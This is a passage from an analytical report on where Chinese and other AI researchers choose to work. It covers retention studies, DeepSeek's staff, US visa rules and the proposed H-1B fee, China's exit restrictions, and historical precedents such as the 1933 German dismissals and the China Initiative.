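Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, whereas the figures above compare different people in different years. MacroPolo's first study had drawn 175 papers at random from NeurIPS 2019 and traced their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and studied or worked at an American institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked up all 100 again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

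This is a little over 2 percent leaving each year, during a period that included the pandemic, tighter visas and indictments of Chinese-born scientists. With only 100 people in the sample, the true proportion who stayed could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. That range includes the historical long-term stay rate of around 90 percent for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate, so the study gives no sign of a large change. Sheehan told KrASIA that the result was "honestly quite surprising".

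By 2025, 41 of the 87 researchers worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. So most were well established, with a house, a laboratory or shares to lose, and many had probably obtained permanent residence. They are therefore a poor guide to what a student finishing a first degree in Hangzhou will do.

The 87 percent figure may be a bit high, for two reasons. The study classed institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as working for an American institution. Six years may also be too short to capture many returns to China. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View*, which groups 10,969 researchers by the year of their doctorate, puts the usual delay before a return at seven to ten years. Anyone in the group of 100 who was still a doctoral student in 2019 may not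 have reached that point.

Younger people do seem more willing to return to China. Among Chinese authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share working in China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025, according to The Economist. This is compatible with the 87 percent because the 28 percent covers a different group. It includes people who studied in Britain or Singapore, and people who went home right after their degree and so never joined the American workforce that Sheehan and Zhuang followed.

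Even so, returnees make up a small part of the Chinese workforce. By 2025, three fifths of authors with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies in China. If all the others went abroad and 28 percent of them came back, returnees account for 11 percentage points of the 68 percent retention rate reported by The Economist. The other 57 points come from people who took all their degrees in China. If the rate of return had stayed at 12 percent, retention would be only about six points lower.

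### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is one of the few frontier labs whose staff outsiders can study, because it publishes long author lists. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They published an update in June 2026 through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It covers 356 researchers across seven papers, up to the one on the V4 model.

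Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Affiliations for the other 85 could not be found, so the true share among all 356 is between 41 and 65 percent. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers were among the 145.

The Economist goes further, reporting that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. Both accounts can be right, because an affiliation abroad may reflect only a short visit. In the 2025 study, Zegart and Johnston found that 24 percent of contributors had some tie to the United States, and 63 percent of those had spent just one year there. Either way, DeepSeek trained models close to the best in the world with staff who had mostly learned their skills in China. Sheehan and Zhuang note that this would have been much harder a decade ago,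 because China then offered few chances to work at the forefront of the field.

The update also reports that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, and Johnston and Zegart conclude that America has a problem keeping the people it trains. Their data can't support this conclusion. People who write papers for a Chinese lab mostly live in China, so a sample of them will always include many returnees and miss nearly everyone who stayed in the United States. Measuring how many American-trained researchers leave requires a sample of people who were in America. Sheehan and Zhuang used such a sample and found that one in ten had gone to China. Johnston and Zegart also found that the length of a stay in the United States did not predict whether someone returned, but this evidence is weak because only 13 of the contributors had spent five years or more there.

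Their claim that Chinese researchers with American experience matter out of proportion to their number is better supported. The 80 contributors with any American affiliation are the most cited group in the pool, averaging 4,108 citations each. A few highly cited researchers can raise an average like that, but Sheehan and Zhuang saw something similar in their ten returnees, who included two company founders, two leaders at large technology firms and five professors at top universities.

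### Who went back, and why

The best-known of the ten is Yang Zhilin, who earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, then returned to China. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. His move had a large consequence, but a headcount gives it no more weight than a postdoc's move.

Most of the returnees who have publicly explained their move are academics, and few work on frontier models. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes two AI researchers. Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants, gave up a professorship at Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Liang Jie, a computer vision specialist, had worked on video technology at Microsoft two decades earlier. The newspaper has covered dozens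 of departures across all fields, and the reasons given include a lack of funding and of chances for Chinese academics to lead projects in the West. Zhang Kai, a scientist at Yale, described one ambition as "impossible for Chinese" in America. Jiang Jianfeng, who works on chips and left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Peking University, called going home a "natural choice". Jiang became a doctoral supervisor 18 months after finishing a PhD, while most academics wait eight to ten years.

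These stories most interested the newspaper's readers, and somebody who has just joined a Chinese state university has good reason to sound patriotic. They also leave out everyone who stayed abroad. He Kaiming, who co-wrote what may be this century's most cited paper, took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong, and did the work for that paper at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. He now holds a tenured post at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind, 凤凰网 reports, although the careers of DeepSeek's staff might have suggested that he would stay in China.

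The Economist's interviews are more useful because the interviewees had less to gain from what they said. Its reporters spoke to early-career researchers who had recently moved back from America or had gone back and forth. Some still thought America was the better place for research, and some complained of long hours and fierce competition at Chinese firms. But they said a strong job market, interesting work and being near their families outweighed these drawbacks. Family also ranked near the top for emigrants in the CSET survey, few of whom had gone to China.

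### Jobs at home or visas abroad

Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay in China: the country's AI industry has more jobs for them, and American visas have become harder to get, especially for graduate students in science. Both are plausible, and either could explain the whole change.

Between 2022 and 2025, the odds that a Chinese-origin researcher works in China rose from 57:43 to 69:31, an increase of 68 percent. In a logit model of choice where pay has a weight of 1, roughly what Akcigit and colleagues found for star inventors, a 68 percent rise in Chinese pay relative to pay abroad would produce this increase. In The News International, Ma describes pay at companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot as "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. If it was about 60 percent of the American level in 2022, which is only a guess, the rise in pay could explain the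 whole shift without any effect from visas.

Now suppose pay did not change. In 2022, 43 percent of Chinese-origin researchers worked abroad. If visa refusals, or the fear of them, had since kept home 28 percent of the people who would otherwise have gone, retention would also have risen to 69 percent. The career records would be identical in both cases, because someone who couldn't get a visa and someone who never wanted one both appear as a person with a first degree from China and a job in China.

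Trends in other countries provide a partial test of whether better jobs in China explain the decline in the United States. In the logit model, better jobs in China reduce every foreign country's share of Chinese-origin researchers by the same proportion. The US share fell by more than half between 2019 and 2025, so the share in all other foreign countries should have fallen from 7 percent to about 3 percent. It seems to have stayed near 6 percent. This suggests that something made the United States in particular less attractive or harder to enter, such as visas, politics or suspicion of Chinese scientists, but I would not put much weight on this evidence.

 

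The 7 percent figure for 2019 represents only about 14 people, and the later figures are what remains after subtracting two estimates. Singapore's universities have also improved a great deal since 2019, which would have drawn Chinese researchers there anyway.

The timing also gives some support to the idea that barriers kept Chinese researchers at home. Retention rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 between 2022 and 2025. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT set off the AI boom, when the United States restricted visas for some Chinese graduate students and the pandemic closed borders. But Indian researchers were also staying home more. According to MacroPolo, nearly all of them worked abroad in 2019, but a fifth worked in India by 2022. Neither China's job market nor rules aimed at Chinese students can explain that change, so the pandemic probably contributed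 in both countries.

The case for jobs is stronger for the years since 2022. Chinese labs now train models near the frontier, and a Chinese researcher can work on them without moving abroad or living in a second language. The Qiming Plan, a state recruitment scheme, also offers returning scientists more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. Ma still thinks visas matter, and in the Washington Post article urged the United States to revoke its 2020 order against some Chinese graduate students.

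That order allows a sharper test because it applies to students from universities with ties to the Chinese military, and OpenReview profiles list each author's university and dates of study. If visas were the main cause, retention should have risen more after 2020 among graduates of those universities than among graduates of similar universities the order didn't cover. If jobs were the main cause, retention should have risen about equally in both groups, since Chinese labs hire from both.

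## What happens when entry and exit rules change

A change in the law can help separate researchers who could not get a visa from those who never wanted one, because it starts on a known date and affects some people but not similar others. Economists call this a natural experiment. The best-studied cases come from the United States, where a foreign researcher has to go through several legal steps, each with its own rules.

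### From student visa to green card

Many foreign AI researchers first come to the United States on an F-1 student visa. After finishing a degree, they can work for a year under a scheme called Optional Practical Training, or for three years if the degree is in science or engineering. Meanwhile, their employer can try to get them an H-1B, the main work visa for skilled employees.

The law caps new H-1B visas at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Employers register candidates in March, and the government holds a lottery if there are too many. Until 2025, each registration had the same chance of selection, recently about 30 percent. A graduate with three years of practical training could enter the lottery three times, for a combined chance of about 66 percent.

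Since early 2026, the H-1B visa lottery has favoured higher salaries. Each registration gets between one and four entries, depending on how the salary compares with local pay for the same occupation. The Department of Homeland Security expected this to give registrations at the top wage level a 61 percent chance of selection and those at the bottom level 15 percent. Over three tries, the chance of being selected at least once would be about 94 percent at the top level and 39 percent at the bottom. If a frontier lab pays a new PhD several times the local norm, the registration gets four entries despite the PhD's lack of experience.

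Universities and non-profit research organizations are exempt from the H-1B cap and can hire at any time of year, but a postdoc who moves from a university to a company normally has to enter the lottery. The visa lasts three years and can be renewed for another three, or longer if an application for permanent residence is far enough along. It is tied to the employer, so a holder who loses their job generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave the country.

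The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no cap and no lottery. An applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three of eight criteria, which include scholarly articles, judging other people's work, a critical role at a distinguished organisation and high pay. A researcher who publishes at NeurIPS, reviews papers for it and works at a leading lab could plausibly meet all four. The main drawback is that an O-1 holder's spouse can't work on the dependent visa. An H-1B holder's spouse can, but only once the holder's application for permanent residence has reached a certain stage.

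Permanent residence, or a green card, removes the dependence on an employer. The government grants about 140,000 a year through employment, including those for family members, and normally no more than 7 percent to people born in any one country. A Canadian citizen born in Bangalore therefore waits in the Indian queue, which is more than ten years long in the usual category for people with advanced degrees. Someone born in France with the same job and qualifications may wait a year or two. The category for extraordinary ability is faster, but people born in India and China have had to queue there too.

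### Where the jobs went when H-1B visas ran short

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) measured what American multinationals do when they can't get visas for skilled workers. It combined visa records with a confidential government survey of 2,263 companies and their staff abroad from 1994 to 2014.

It used two natural experiments. The first was a 70 percent cut in the H-1B cap in 2004. For several years before the cut, companies had been able to get all the visas they asked for, and since then the cap has bound every year. Glennon measured each company's dependence on H-1Bs by its applications in 2001, divided by its American workforce, and estimated this equation:

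ln(staff abroad) = firm, country and year effects + β·(H-1B dependence × after 2004) + error

The fixed effects remove lasting differences between companies and between countries, and anything that affected all of them in a given year. β measures how much faster employment abroad grew at the companies the cut hurt most. Heavy users of H-1Bs increased their staff abroad by 27 percent more than companies that had not applied for any.

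Glennon found no difference in growth linked to H-1B dependence in 2002 or 2003. A gap appeared only from 2005, and it remained after allowing for separate trends in each industry. These results make it less likely that the gap arose simply because heavy users included many technology companies, which might have expanded in India anyway.

The second experiment is better evidence against the objection. In April 2007 and April 2008, so many petitions arrived in the first week that the government chose among them at random. Companies with similar needs therefore ended up with different numbers of visas by luck. For each visa refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most international companies hired 0.9.

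For companies that already have a large foreign network, visa refusals move jobs abroad almost one for one. For the average multinational, four jobs in ten reappear abroad. The other six didn't necessarily go to Americans, since a company may also leave a post empty. Glennon told Quartz that companies have more options than hiring an immigrant or an American in the United States.

The 0.4 figure is approximate because Glennon had to infer how many visas companies wanted from the dates on their paperwork. The person hired abroad also may not be the one who was refused a US visa. But at companies' existing foreign offices, the extra jobs were concentrated in research and development, which makes the result more relevant to AI.

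The growth was mostly in India, China and Canada. Growth in India and China makes sense because 85 percent of H-1B petitions were for people from those two countries. But Canadians have their own work visa under a trade agreement and barely need the H-1B. Glennon suggests that companies used Canada to employ immigrants the United States would not admit. Microsoft opened an office in Canada in 2007 amid trouble getting American visas.

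Frontier labs have strong reasons not to move research jobs abroad. Glennon notes that tacit knowledge is hard to pass on at a distance, that research is more efficient when done in one place, and that companies need to protect secrets. American multinationals still spent 85 percent of their research budgets at home in 2018. But researchers can use a lab's chips over a network, and several leading labs already have research offices in London or Zurich. After a year in such an office, an employee is also eligible for an L-1, a visa without an annual cap for transfers within a company. A visa refusal may therefore only delay a researcher's move to a large lab's American offices by a year.

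### The 2020 order on Chinese graduate students

A student refused a visa has no employer to move them to another office. The May 2020 US order barring some Chinese graduate students could therefore do more harm than an H-1B refusal, at least to American labs. It applies to people on student or exchange visas who have studied at, worked for or received money from a Chinese institution that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. The order was still in force when the Carnegie Endowment published its count of AI researchers in September 2026.

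Researchers at CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start graduate courses in science and engineering in the United States each year. The estimate is uncertain partly because the government has not published its list of affected institutions. Even a student whose university is not on the list can't be sure of that, and may apply elsewhere to be safe.

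In 2019, 56 percent of NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States. If the order had turned away 26 percent of them (5,000 out of 19,000), the share would have fallen to about 41 percent. It actually fell to about 25 percent by 2025, so the order directly explains roughly half of the decline at most.

The true contribution is probably much smaller, because many of the 2025 authors began their doctorates before June 2020, and most of them had already entered the country by then. The estimate could be too low if the covered universities, which include engineering schools with strong AI departments, produce an unusually large share of AI researchers. Even then, a large part of the decline must have another cause, such as the growth of China's own AI industry.

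The effect should grow as more students who applied after 2020 finish their doctorates. According to IANS, experts similarly caution that many researchers in the Carnegie count chose America years before the newer visa limits existed.

The order has become less effective at holding back Chinese AI. In 2020, a student barred from America lost access to much of the best training in the field. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the Hoover Institution's argument that visa curbs alone can no longer close the talent gap, because China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained or worked abroad. A barred student can now do a doctorate in Beijing and join one of the companies that the order's supporters worry about.

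### The six-figure H-1B fee

In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. Jacobs (2025), in *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation*, notes that existing visa holders were exempt and that the Secretary of Homeland Security could waive the fee in the national interest. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, people already in the country who changed from another visa were also exempt. A lab could therefore avoid the fee when hiring a Chinese citizen who had just finished a doctorate at Stanford, but not one who had just finished in Zurich.

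Twenty states sued over the Trump administration's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them in June 2026, CBS News reports in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He found that the fee was a tax Congress had not authorised and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking, according to *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). A federal judge in Washington had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025.

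In July, an appeals court refused to restore the fee because the administration had not shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). The court only refused to suspend the June decision, and the appeal was still pending in late August, although Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026), a notice to its foreign staff and students, describes the court as upholding that decision. Trump has since extended the fee to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*), but the extension has no practical effect unless a court lifts the June ruling.

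The administration is trying a second legal route. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a rule proposed in August, relies on the department's power to set fees that recover the cost of the immigration system. DHS added up $8.78 billion in costs at several agencies, including the immigration courts, and divided the total by the 85,000 visas available each year to get a fee of $103,265. The fee has little to do with the cost of handling an H-1B petition. DHS considered spreading the cost across all immigration applicants, but decided that H-1B employers were better able to pay.

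| | Fee of September 2025 | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Company hires a foreign graduate already in the US | Usually no fee | Fee |
| Company hires someone from abroad | Fee | Fee |
| University hires someone from abroad | Fee | No fee |
| Legal position | Extended to September 2027, but a court ruling prevents collection | Proposal; comments closed on 24 September 2026 |

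The first fee would have applied to a university hiring a postdoc from Paris, while the second would apply to a company hiring a student from a nearby university. If both took effect, a company hiring from abroad under the cap would owe $203,265.

### Who could afford it

The proposed fee would hardly affect a frontier lab's choice of researchers. Kabir reported that Anthropic's costs average $107,000 per employee per month, which is more than the fee. The fee would not apply again when the visa is extended, so it would add about 1.3 percent to the cost of employing a researcher for six years.

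The proposed H-1B fee might even benefit a rich lab. A lab that loses a visa lottery cannot buy a place for its candidate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects the fee to cut demand so sharply that some of the 85,000 visas could go unused, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026). Every lab willing to pay would then get its visas. Cozen O'Connor's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) explains that employers would owe the money only after winning a place. Some might therefore still enter candidates and decide later whether to pay, and the government could then offer the unused places to others.

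Lower-paying employers already seem to be dropping out of the H-1B lottery. Registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). It is hard to say how much of this the original fee caused, because the lottery began to favour high salaries in the same season. Outsourcing firms tend to pay modest salaries and recruit in India, so both changes hurt them. Their withdrawal improves the odds of selection for other employers, including the labs.

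Start-ups are in a much worse position. The fee equals 69 percent of the first year's salary for an engineer paid $150,000, and Alston & Bird (2026) notes that it would apply whatever the company's size. Start-ups also tend to offer shares in place of some salary, which doesn't help in a lottery weighted by wages, and they rarely have a foreign office where the employee could work instead. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee in 2023 that start-ups are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants.

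The H-1B fee would hurt ordinary start-ups most, and a less known researcher might have done their first important work at one of them. A well-funded AI start-up founded by famous researchers can pay the fee, and its staff may qualify for the O-1. Someone who already has an H-1B at a large company could still move to a start-up without incurring the fee, because the move doesn't count against the cap.

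Universities would be exempt from the proposed fee as employers, but it could still affect their students. McKenzie (2026) points out that companies would have to pay it for foreigners with advanced degrees from American universities. A 22-year-old in Chennai choosing between doctorates in Pittsburgh and Toronto has to guess which employers will sponsor graduates five or six years later. If only the richest companies will, Pittsburgh is a riskier choice, even for a student who would eventually have been good enough to work at one.

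There is no good estimate of how many students reason this way. *Scientific Talent in America* (2026), a briefing by the Association of American Universities, reports a 17 percent fall in new international enrolment in autumn 2025. The H-1B fee can't have caused much of that fall, because most courses had begun before Trump announced the fee on 19 September. Delays to student visa interviews and refusals over minor offences are more likely causes, along with a full or partial travel ban on citizens of 39 countries.

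The AAU also lists possible restrictions on Optional Practical Training, which could matter more to a future AI researcher than the fee. If graduates lost their three years of work after the degree, many would get one try in the lottery instead of three, and no lab could make up the difference by paying a fee. Based on the DHS forecast, the chance of getting an H-1B would then fall from 94 to 61 percent for a candidate at the top wage level and from 39 to 15 percent for one at the bottom.

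*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a digest of a CNA news article, quotes Li, an analyst at RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, who calls this pattern "segmentation". Elite researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less. The American rules fit this description well because they rely on salary, fame and an employer's wealth, which few people have at the start of a career.

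### What other countries offer

Several governments have tried to attract people deterred by American policy. Britain's Global Talent visa is probably the most convenient for an established researcher. It has no annual cap and requires no job offer. Holders can change employers freely, and their spouses can work. However, applicants normally pay for the visa themselves, and at 2025 rates a five-year visa cost an adult almost £6,000 in fees and health charges. London has a frontier lab, which most competing destinations lack.

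Canada has made the most direct offer to people in America. In July 2023 it opened a three-year work permit to American H-1B visa holders and reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. That is strong evidence of interest, but the applicants came from every skilled occupation. Applying was also cheap and did not commit anyone to moving, so some applicants probably wanted the permit as insurance against losing their American job. The AAU reports that Canada plans a new accelerated route for H-1B holders and is spending $1.2 billion to attract foreign scientists and students and to bring Canadian researchers home.

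The European Union has mainly offered money for academic research. The AAU puts the EU's programme to attract researchers at $565 million over two years. That money has to cover every field of science, but it would pay Anthropic's staff for only about a month. At Aix-Marseille University in France, 300 people in the United States applied to a scheme with money for 15. With 20 applicants for each place, the limit was evidently the number of funded posts rather than visas. A frontier researcher would also need far more computing power than such a post usually provides.

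China introduced its K visa for young science and technology graduates in October 2025. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, which makes it more flexible on paper than the H-1B. The AAU describes it as a visa for study or work, but the official announcement listed exchanges in education, science and culture, along with business and entrepreneurship, and did not clearly include ordinary employment. Even a generous visa might have limited appeal, since few non-Chinese respondents to the 2019 survey said they would consider moving to China.

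No government appears to publish how many AI researchers have used these schemes. The Carnegie count covers papers submitted in May 2025, before the K visa existed, so it doesn't help much with the newest schemes. An analyst could learn more by matching later conference authors to their previous country of work and comparing arrivals before and after each scheme began.

### China's limits on leaving

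China also has the legal power to stop its researchers from going abroad. Its exit and entry law, in force since 2013, allows the authorities to stop a citizen from leaving if the government decides that the departure might endanger national security or interests. The law does not mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to cover someone who knows how a leading model works. The Straits Times has also covered newer entry and exit rules, on matters such as remote work, drones and mobile phones.

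Evidence that officials restrict AI staff's travel comes from press reports, mostly with unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which the newspaper described as guidance, not a formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Two weeks later, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and could not travel freely. DeepSeek's owner, the investment firm High-Flyer, reportedly held the passports.

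In a more serious case, the Financial Times reported in March 2026 that China had stopped two founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta. The authorities had reportedly called the two men to Beijing for a meeting. Other Chinese founders living abroad could reasonably conclude that even a short trip home is risky.

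These limits cannot explain why more Chinese AI researchers stay in China. Retention had already reached 69 percent in the Carnegie count, which covers researchers who submitted papers only two or three months after the first reports of restrictions. The reported restrictions also affect senior people at a few companies, while most of those who stay are younger and less well known. But the restrictions may be effective for that small senior group, because missing a conference in San Francisco makes it harder to meet a future employer, and a researcher without a passport can't accept an offer abroad.

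Exit bans could deter more people from returning than the number of actual bans suggests, because a researcher who returns gives up the chance to reverse the decision. In an invented example, a researcher in California has an 80 percent chance of liking a job in China, worth 0.3 units of utility more than staying, and a 20 percent chance of disliking it, worth 1 unit less. If they can easily leave again, the expected gain is 0.24 units. If they can't, it is 0.04. In the logit model, if the two places are otherwise equally attractive, the share who return falls from 56 to 51 percent, although only one in five would have wanted to leave again.

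China would lose few researchers in total if an exit ban deterred people from returning, because returnees are only a small part of its AI workforce. The loss could still matter, since DeepSeek's contributors with American experience were its most cited group. People with a spouse, a house or a green card in America have the most to lose from an exit ban, and they are often the experienced researchers Chinese labs want most.

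Nobody seems to have measured yet whether the reported travel restrictions deter researchers from returning to China. The return rate among Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, but almost all of those moves came before the restrictions. A better test would look at researchers who return after 2025 and compare how many join frontier labs with how many join Chinese universities that do little sensitive work. If fear of losing the right to travel matters, fewer people should return to the labs, even where the labs pay more.

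## What happens when politics turn against scientists

Visa rules mostly affect people trying to enter a country, but governments can also drive out scientists who already work there by firing them, investigating them or cutting their funding. Economists have measured the results best in the most extreme case, Nazi Germany, where the scientists had no choice. The American cases since 2018 are closer to what a frontier AI researcher might face, but the evidence on them is weaker.

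### The German dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. The law applied to anyone with even one Jewish grandparent. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 1,111 researchers, about 15 percent of the total.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, studied mathematics, where 41 of 224 professors lost their posts. They were on average seven years younger than the colleagues who stayed, and much more influential. They had written 31 percent of the whole group's papers in leading journals, and their share of the citations to those papers was 47 percent.

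Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin lost five of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. In 1934 the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert, Göttingen's most famous mathematician, how mathematics was doing there without Jews, and Hilbert replied that there was "really none any more".

Waldinger used these uneven losses to measure how good professors affect their students. This is normally hard to measure because the best students choose the best departments. But most of the affected students had enrolled before 1933, when they could not have known which departments would lose professors. He compared the careers of 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938.

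If the average quality of a department's professors (measured by citations) fell by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor fell by 10 points. These effects are large, since only 24 percent of all students published their dissertation in a top journal and 19 percent became full professors.

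Established scientists depended less on their department colleagues. In *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of a professor's department made no difference to their output, although the quality of their co-authors did. When a country loses senior researchers, therefore, most of the local damage is to students, and it shows up years later.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) also compared the effects of losing scientists with those of losing buildings and equipment in wartime bombing. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. This comparison may not hold for AI, because a frontier lab can do very little without its chips, while German departments of the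 1930s needed little equipment by modern standards.

### What the United States gained

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) is about the chemists who left. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers in Germany and Austria, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States.

The economists compared 166 technical fields in which German academic chemists held American patents. Émigrés to the United States had patents in 60 of these fields, and only other German chemists had patents in the remaining 106. Between 1920 and 1970, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent after 1933 in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

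Moser and colleagues ran a second version of the analysis to address the possibility that the émigrés simply joined fields that were about to boom in America. It used the fields in which all the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody was choosing a field with exile in mind, and gave an estimate of 71 percent.

The higher number suggests that the émigrés ended up in fields with worse prospects, and antisemitism in America probably contributed. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. Neither estimate is precise, and the effect shrinks noticeably once the economists account for each field's existing trend.

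Most of the extra patents came from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive, and most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. So 26 émigrés changed what many more Americans worked on. That makes it more plausible that a few returnees from the United States could matter a great deal to a Chinese AI lab, even though they are a small part of its staff.

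Newcomers do not always have this effect. Moser and colleagues cite a study which found that American mathematicians published less after Soviet mathematicians in the same specialities came to America, probably because the newcomers competed with them for journal pages and other resources that were fixed in the short run. Frontier AI has been expanding fast enough that the chemists are probably the better comparison.

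### What an expulsion can show about choice

The Nazi law dismissed scientists for their ancestry or politics, regardless of ambition or talent. The studies are good evidence of what scientists are worth to a country, because the people who left were not simply those with the best offers abroad. But the studies provide little evidence of how scientists choose where to work. A fired professor could not have stayed at any salary, so we cannot infer from the departure how much hostility that person would have tolerated. Of the very few dismissed mathematicians who did not leave Germany, most died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

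The émigrés' destinations are also weak evidence of preference, because most people went where they were offered a post and allowed in. Of the dismissed chemists, 26 found work in the United States and 26 in Britain, while Latin America came next with six. Britain was closer and its universities more familiar, and Oxford and Cambridge were keen to hire the most prominent exiles. American consuls were grudging with visas, and many American universities in the 1930s were reluctant to employ Jews.

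One group did have some choice, because the law at first exempted Jews who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many of them left anyway, according to Waldinger, including Richard von Mises, who worked on aerodynamics at the University of Berlin. They left because of what they expected to happen, and they were right, since the government withdrew the exemption in 1935. Researchers could also leave early under a much milder government, for instance if those with secure visas think the rules will change. But the exempted professors had just watched their colleagues lose their jobs, and few scientists elsewhere have had such a clear warning.

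### Two migrations in weather forecasting

Scientists who worked on early computer models of the weather moved more freely. In *The First Compute Arms Race*, Yang (2025) treats the field as a precedent for national AI strategies. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish-American who had been the first head of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), returned to Sweden after the Second World War. Yang attributes his return partly to temperament and origin, and partly to the Swedish government, which created a chair at Stockholm University. Rossby invited many former colleagues to join him as visitors. In 1954 Sweden became the first country to produce real-time forecasts by computer, a year before the United States.

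Almost a dozen graduate students of Shigekata Syono, who founded the field in Japan, emigrated to American universities in the 1950s and early 1960s. Research money and jobs were scarce in Japan, and the United States made immigration easy for foreign scientists.

Rossby returned to Sweden because it was home and offered him a good post, and the Japanese students moved for their careers, so neither case is about people fleeing a government. Rossby's return also succeeded only because Sweden had a suitable computer. The state had built its own after learning in 1948 that American export controls would make it hard to buy one, and for a while in 1953 Sweden had the fastest machine in the world. A country that attracts a famous AI researcher today without enough computing power for their work should expect less benefit.

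### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme meant to stop espionage by the Chinese government. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, it led to charges against about two dozen academic scientists, most of Chinese origin, and focused more on people with any affiliation to China than on spying. Several prosecutions failed, including that of MIT professor Gang Chen. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

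Two dozen people is a tiny fraction of the Chinese scientists in America, so any large effect must have come from fear among the rest. Xie, Lin and colleagues measured both the fear and the departures in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Their survey reached 1,304 academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2023). The figures below come from China Daily (2023), also a state outlet, and from a brief by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy.

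| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with researchers or institutions in China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoided applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Feared conducting research | 42% |

The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, and academics who felt threatened had more reason to respond. Even so, most of the scientists intended to stay, according to SCCEI.

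Xie and colleagues used the affiliations listed on more than 200 million papers to track where scientists worked. After 2018, the number of China-born scientists leaving the United States rose by 75 percent, and two thirds of those who left went to China.

The China Initiative probably caused only part of this rise. Departures had been growing steadily before it began. Chinese universities were getting better and richer, the pandemic disrupted many careers, and having more Chinese scientists in America would lead to more departures even if each scientist were no more likely to leave.

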